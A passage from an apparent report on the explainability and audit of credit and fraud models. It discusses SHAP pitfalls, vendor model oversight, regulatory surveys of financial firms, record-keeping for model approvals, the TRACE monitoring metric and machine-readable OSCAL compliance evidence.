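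Requiring it makes sense because a tool can apply the right formula and still give misleading results. Credit data often use a code such as 999 to mark a missing value. If the tool treats the code as a real number, an applicant with no delinquencies on file might appear to have had one 999 months ago. A common remedy, described by FinRegLab, is to turn the code into a separate yes-or-no feature with its own reason.

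Applicants with unusual records can also get Shapley values near zero for every feature. The values may be correct, but the four features with the largest values are poor reasons to give for a refusal, and "limited credit history" may be clearer.

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that simple data preparation steps, such as sorting values into ranges, can make a feature look more or less important. A developer could use this to make a sensitive feature such as age appear harmless. A validator who receives only the prepared data and the SHAP output would be unlikely to notice, so the review has to include the original values and the steps that changed them.

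All three problems depend on the model and its data, so a bank can approve SHAP once as a method but still has to test how it works with each credit model.

### Credit models from outside vendors

Smaller banks often buy their credit models because they lack the staff and data to build them. Some use only a general credit score, refuse everyone below a cut-off such as 650, and take the reasons for the refusal from the company that supplies the score. The bank is still responsible for the accuracy of those reasons.

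According to FinRegLab, some vendors routinely provide detailed reports on their models' features, structure and tests, while others share much less to protect their intellectual property. A bank has the most leverage before it signs the contract. FinRegLab suggests asking about, among other things, the features, the explanation tools, any tests of the refusal reasons with their results, and how the vendor announces updates.

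Reviewing the answers takes expertise, and FinRegLab points out that banks often turn to vendors because they lack it. A bank in this position can use outside validators, which the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept under SR 26-2. Groups of banks may also share the work of checking a vendor, although each bank remains responsible for its own use of the model.

A bank can partly check a vendor's reasons without seeing the vendor's code. If the vendor will rescore altered applications and disclose which features belong to each reason, the bank can run the substitution check itself. If the vendor won't rescore applications, the bank can still compare the reasons with its own records. It might look for notices that cite a bankruptcy the applicant never had, or for near-identical applicants who received different reasons. These checks can expose errors, but they can't show that the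 listed reasons were the ones that mattered most.

Some people in the industry want federal regulators to supervise vendors directly, or a standards body to certify them. Either would spare hundreds of banks from repeating the same review, and an examiner could see trade secrets that a customer can't. But certification would cover the vendor's technology and controls in general, so each bank would still have to check the model on its own applicants, with its own cut-off and wording.

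Many of the banks that depend most on vendors are too small to be SR 26-2's main audience, but they must still give applicants accurate reasons. If a vendor will neither rescore applications nor explain how it maps features to reasons, the bank can file the vendor's test results but has no independent evidence that the reasons it sends applicants are correct.

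## How widely the tools are used and how their output is recorded for audit

Many UK financial firms also depend on AI from outside vendors, and UK regulators have surveyed firms about AI four times since 2019. In the 2024 survey, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, asked firms which explanation methods they use. The Bank published the results as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The 118 respondents included 50 UK banks, 18 international banks and 19 insurers.

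### Use in financial firms

Three-quarters of the firms already used AI, and 81% of those applied some explanation method. The most common methods were feature importance (72%), a general ranking of features, and SHAP (64%). Boosted trees such as XGBoost were the most common type of model, which may help explain SHAP's popularity, since Tree SHAP is fast on them. More than half of the firms used three or more methods. Krishna and colleagues found that the methods often disagree, and the figures don't show what these firms do when that happens.

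Among firms that used AI or planned to, 34% reported a complete understanding of the technology and 46% a partial one. These percentages imply that about half or more of the firms with an explanation method did not claim complete understanding. The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to models bought from third parties.

Dependence on third parties has since grown, according to the regulators' latest survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part and 105 of them answered the full set of questions. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems, and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024. About a third of respondents named limited transparency as an obstacle to using third-party AI. Generative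 AI made up 56% of all systems, so toolkits built for models with a fixed list of features suit a minority of what these firms now run.

Surveys give conflicting impressions of how well firms control their AI. The IIF (2025), a trade association for financial institutions, worked with the accounting firm EY to survey 56 institutions and described "strong governance and oversight techniques". Deloitte's *AI Adoption in Financial Institutions*, based on a September 2025 survey of 87 banks and 49 insurers in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, reports persistent gaps in governance.

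The research firm FT Longitude surveyed 300 bank executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports that only 18% said their banks had fully working governance processes built into their use of AI models, and that 63% would consider a less transparent system if it performed better. All of these organisations have an interest in the subject. The IIF represents the industry, Deloitte sells advice on governance, and the software companies SAS and Microsoft sponsored the FT Longitude survey.

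*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covers 628 organisations, including 130 regulators. Of the regulators, 56% named opaque models and lack of explainability among the top risks. Primary responsibility for AI lies with the regulated institution according to 38% of regulators, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors. A firm that expects its vendor to share the responsibility may not keep enough evidence of its own.

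All of these surveys concern finance, so they are a poor guide to hospitals, recruiters or government departments, where use may well be lower.

### What self-reported use cannot show

The 2024 figures count firms rather than models. A large UK bank in the survey typically had 39 uses of AI, and it counts as a SHAP user even if it runs SHAP on only one of them. The figures also don't distinguish firms whose developers use SHAP to look for bugs from firms whose validators use it to approve models.

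The firms were not a random sample. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), by the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that the 2026 survey was voluntary, so firms that were proud of their practices may have been more willing to respond. They were also answering their own supervisors, which may have influenced their answers. Even in a random sample of this size, the 64% figure for SHAP would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The regulators caution against comparing years directly because the respondents and the scope changed.

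A firm can truthfully report that it uses SHAP without knowing whether the results are accurate or whether anyone acted on them. Someone has to check the records to find out.

### What a complete record holds

A record is complete if a competent person who was not involved could repeat the calculation and see why the organisation accepted the result. The table lists what a record of a model's approval must contain to meet this standard.

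| Part of the record | What to keep | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data | Version numbers and a hash of each file | Confirm that the explained model is the one in use |
| Method and settings | Software version, output scale, number of samples, random seed | Repeat the calculation |
| Reference group | The actual rows and the reason for choosing them | Test whether another reasonable group changes the ranking |
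| Results | Every attribution, before anyone groups or drops features | Find important features that the summary leaves out |
| Reviewer's judgement | What the reviewer expected, tested and found | Distinguish a review from a signature |
| Exceptions | The problem, who accepted it, why and until when | Check whether a temporary exception has expired |
| Sign-off | Name, role and date | Confirm that an independent person approved the model before launch |

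A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing anything in the file almost certainly changes the code, so an auditor can compute the hash of the model in production and compare it with the recorded one. A match identifies the file but is not evidence of the model's quality.

Refusal notices also need a separate record for each decision. The lender has to keep the applicant's data as they were on the day of the decision, because a credit bureau may later correct or update them. It also has to keep the model version, the attributions, the version of the list that maps features to reasons, the result of any fixed rules and the notice itself. Exact methods such as interventional Tree SHAP let the lender recompute the attributions from the saved data, the model version and the reference rows.

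Reference rows describe real people, so privacy law may limit how long a lender can keep them. If the lender deletes the rows, it can no longer check the old attributions it has on file. It can at least remove names and account numbers, which the model does not use.

### Model cards, inventories and governance platforms

Organisations usually keep this material in several places. A model inventory lists every model with its owner, risk rating and status. A model card is a short document that describes one model's purpose, performance and limits. A global feature ranking fits on the card, but the reference rows and full attributions don't, so the card should link to them. It should also state which model version the ranking describes.

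Governance platforms manage model approvals. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) names VerifyWise, Modulos and Credo AI as examples and lists typical functions, such as controlling who can see or change a record, collecting formal statements of approval and displaying dashboards for regulators. A platform can show who approved a model and when, but it shows whether the approver tested the explanation only if the organisation requires them to record that.

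Cilla Ugarte and colleagues see two weaknesses in the existing tools. Model cards are static, so they do not reflect new training runs, and each platform stores evidence in its own format, which makes it hard to move. The format problem matters most to an organisation that must keep records after changing software suppliers, as it might under a ten-year retention rule like the one in the RBI's draft.

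### TRACE

A validation record covers a model at one moment, while the explanations of live decisions may get worse as the cases change. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes to measure what share of a live system's decisions the organisation can explain to a set standard, and to track that share over time. The procedure works as follows:

1. Each week, sample 500 decisions, with extra cases from high-risk categories.
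2. Give each decision's explanation a quality score.
3. Compute the share of decisions that score below a threshold, here 0.75. Pathak calls this share the Explainability Debt Score.
4. Fit a straight line to the weekly shares and project when it will cross an agreed limit, here 0.25.
5. Each day, check 100 decisions from each critical category against a stricter threshold. A single decision below it means that the category fails.
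6. Look for features whose values have shifted since training, and have experts judge each month whether the explanations are acceptable.
7. If a combined warning score gets too high, send high-risk decisions to a person. Then restrict the model's use, add explanation methods, retrain the model or replace it with a directly interpretable one.

The quality score in the second step is

$$Q = 0.5\,C + 0.3\,A + 0.2\,S$$

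Coverage ($C$) is the share of the variation in the prediction that the top eight SHAP features account for. Agreement ($A$) is how closely SHAP's and LIME's rankings of the top features match, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Stability ($S$) is how similar this week's explanations are to last week's for comparable decisions.

Suppose coverage and stability are both 0.9 for one refusal. The top five features form ten pairs, and SHAP and LIME put six of them in the same order and four in the opposite order, so $A$ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The score is 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.69, which is below the threshold. If LIME had agreed completely with SHAP, the score would have been 0.93 with the same SHAP values.

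This is a serious flaw because the two methods measure different things. LIME also did little better than random choice on complex models in tests by Blattner and colleagues, so an accurate SHAP explanation can fail because a poor LIME explanation contradicts it. None of the three components checks the explanation against the model's behaviour, so a wrong explanation can also pass if it is concentrated on a few features, stable and shared by both methods.

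It is also easy to improve the score without improving the explanations. A decision counts as unexplained only if none of the available methods reaches the threshold, so adding another method cannot raise the share of unexplained decisions and may lower it, even if the new method is worse than the old ones. Pathak recognises the general risk of gaming and lists resistance to it as a subject for future research.

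### The one test of TRACE

Pathak applied TRACE for a year to a neural network that screened 50,000 financial transactions a day for fraud. Its accuracy held steady at about 98%, but the share of poorly explained decisions rose:

| Week | 1 | 13 | 26 | 39 | 42 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share below the threshold | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The table shows that the share was 0.23 on the day of the audit, still below the limit of 0.25. This contradicts the main claim that by week 26, TRACE had predicted the share would cross the limit in about week 50, shortly before regulatory auditors arrived in week 52.

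Pathak also reports an increase of 0.008 a week, but a rise from 0.11 to 0.23 over the year is about 0.002 a week. At 0.008 a week, the share would have risen from 0.17 in week 26 to the limit in week 36. At the rate in the table, it would have reached the limit in about week 59.

A second headline result has a similar problem. Transactions above $10,000 supposedly made up 12% of the volume but contributed 0.18 of the 0.23 share of decisions that were poorly explained. Even if all of those decisions had been poorly explained, they could have contributed only 0.12. The weekly samples deliberately overrepresented large transactions, which could raise their contribution, but then 0.23 would overstate the share for the whole system.

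Some of the changes are also too small to interpret. With 500 decisions a week, a share of 0.20 has a margin of error of about 0.035, so the dip to 0.19 after the organisation restricted the model's use could be due to chance. The results don't include acceptance rates from the monthly expert reviews. The organisation is anonymous, and Pathak has filed a provisional US patent application on parts of TRACE. The case doesn't provide enough evidence to choose a threshold.

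Sampling live decisions is still useful, and a lender can do it with a better score. Each week it could take a sample of refusals, run the substitution check from its validation work on the stated reasons, and record the share that pass. Separate figures for large loans or particular customer groups would show whether a good average hides poor results in one category.

### Evidence in the OSCAL format

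People often write compliance evidence by hand long after the event. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues instead want the software that trains a model to produce the evidence, in a machine-readable format. They adapt OSCAL (Open Security Controls Assessment Language), a NIST format for recording security requirements and test results. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, requires OSCAL.

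A compliance officer first writes each requirement into a policy file. One example from the paper requires a ratio comparing outcomes for women and men to be at least 0.8. The entry gives the source of that threshold, a US guideline known as the four-fifths rule, the risk it addresses, and whether to log the failure, warn the developer or stop the run if the model fails.

The developer then adds a few lines around the training code. Each time the code runs, the software records hashes of the data and the model, the hardware, the packages installed and the functions the code called. It computes the measures in the policy file and compares them with the thresholds. It writes one file of results and, if anything failed, another listing the problems to fix. An auditor can follow a failed test back to the risk, the planned treatment and the policy behind it.

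Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried this on two systems. The first was a logistic regression trained on a public German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, with five requirements:

| Requirement | Result | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between the two classes | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Gender ratio in the data | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Age ratio in the data | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
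| Accuracy | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| Gender gap in predictions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

The software caught the age disparity and opened an item for someone to fix it, but the example shows why people still have to read the file. The table records the gender requirement as a pass with a ratio of 0.818, but a breakdown by gender gives rates of 35.16% and 27.68%, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail the 0.80 threshold. The age threshold, at 0.50, is far more lenient. The format has a field for justifying a threshold, but software can't judge whether the justification is sound.

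The second system was a ready-made model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The software recorded 37 results for different groups of patients, although the paper does not report their values. The two trials show that the software can produce valid OSCAL files for quite different models, but not that the files help auditors find more faults. Regulators would still have to recognise the format before relying on it. The software has not been tested on language models. The paper's lead author founded the company that maintains it.

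Neither trial included a requirement about explanations, but an organisation could add one because the software accepts new measures. For the sample clause, the measure could count how many of the ten main features stay on the list when the reference group changes, with a threshold of eight. The run would then produce the version numbers, settings and results automatically. A person would still have to judge in writing whether each effect makes sense, and approve any exceptions.

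The software saves its files in a local folder, so a developer could repeat a run until it passed and delete the failed results. Sending every result straight to an archive that developers can't edit would prevent this.

Both proposals give August 2026 as the start date for the EU's duties for high-risk systems. Those duties have been postponed, so organisations have longer to try out such methods before they need them to comply.

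### What audits and enforcement have found

Bank supervisors usually keep their findings about individual firms confidential, so outsiders seldom learn whether a missing or wrong explanation counted against a firm. General findings are easier to obtain. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects good and poor practices drawn partly from the regulator's supervisory work. The guidance helps firms apply existing rules to AI, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

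Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect the FCA to act on problems it has detected at more than 200 financial companies. That figure covers failings in the use of AI generally, so it is not a count of firms with poor explanation records.

Pathak gives a rare account of an audit that centred on explaining a model's decision. The auditors picked one declined transaction and asked why the fraud model had declined it. The team had both SHAP and LIME but could not show that the explanation of the decision met the required standard, and months of investigation followed. Pathak is also proposing a remedy, and nobody else can check the account, but any organisation can ask itself the auditors' question.

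The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo independent audits. Yoo cites critics of the early audit reports, who found that a formal audit can still be weak if nobody has specified the criteria or what counts as relevant evidence. A policy that asks only for "SHAP output" in explanation records has the same defect.

### Whether filing explanations becomes a formality

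A developer can satisfy many policies by putting a chart in a folder, even if nobody reads it. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues argue that most teams already treat compliance as paperwork, with risk registers and slides that have no connection to the code. They give no figures, but the 2026 UK survey is consistent with their claim. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that answered in full had AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews.

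Reviewers may not provide much protection, since most of the data scientists Kaur and colleagues tested could not explain what a SHAP chart showed. Automation could make this worse by adding a file for every training run. The archive would then grow much faster than anyone could read it, and its size might reassure managers. Yoo's test with mismatched readings showed that a long list of evidence does not prove quality.

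A record can be valuable even if nobody reads it when it is filed. Suppose a refused applicant challenges a lender's decision three years later, after the lender has replaced the model. If the old model, data and settings are on file, an expert can recompute the reasons for the refusal and rerun the application without the late payments to see whether the decision changes. Without those files, neither side can establish why the applicant was refused.

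Routine records also help a lender find everyone affected by a mistake. After SHAP's March 2025 correction for some tree models, a lender could use logged software versions to identify the notices that might be wrong, but could not do this with saved pictures of charts alone.

This reply justifies keeping the inputs and settings, but it is a weak reason to keep the chart alone. It also depends on someone eventually bringing a challenge, and most refused applicants have no reason to suspect that a plausible explanation is false. The organisation therefore has to challenge some of its own records.

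An auditor can count how often validators send a file back. If a validator has approved 200 files without an exception, the auditor has good reason to reopen a few, although the developers may be excellent. The auditor can also choose 60 past refusals at random and have someone outside the original team recompute the reasons. If all 60 match, the share of refusals whose reasons the lender cannot reproduce is probably below 5%. A reason can be reproducible and still wrong, so the auditor should also run the substitution check on the same 60 cases.
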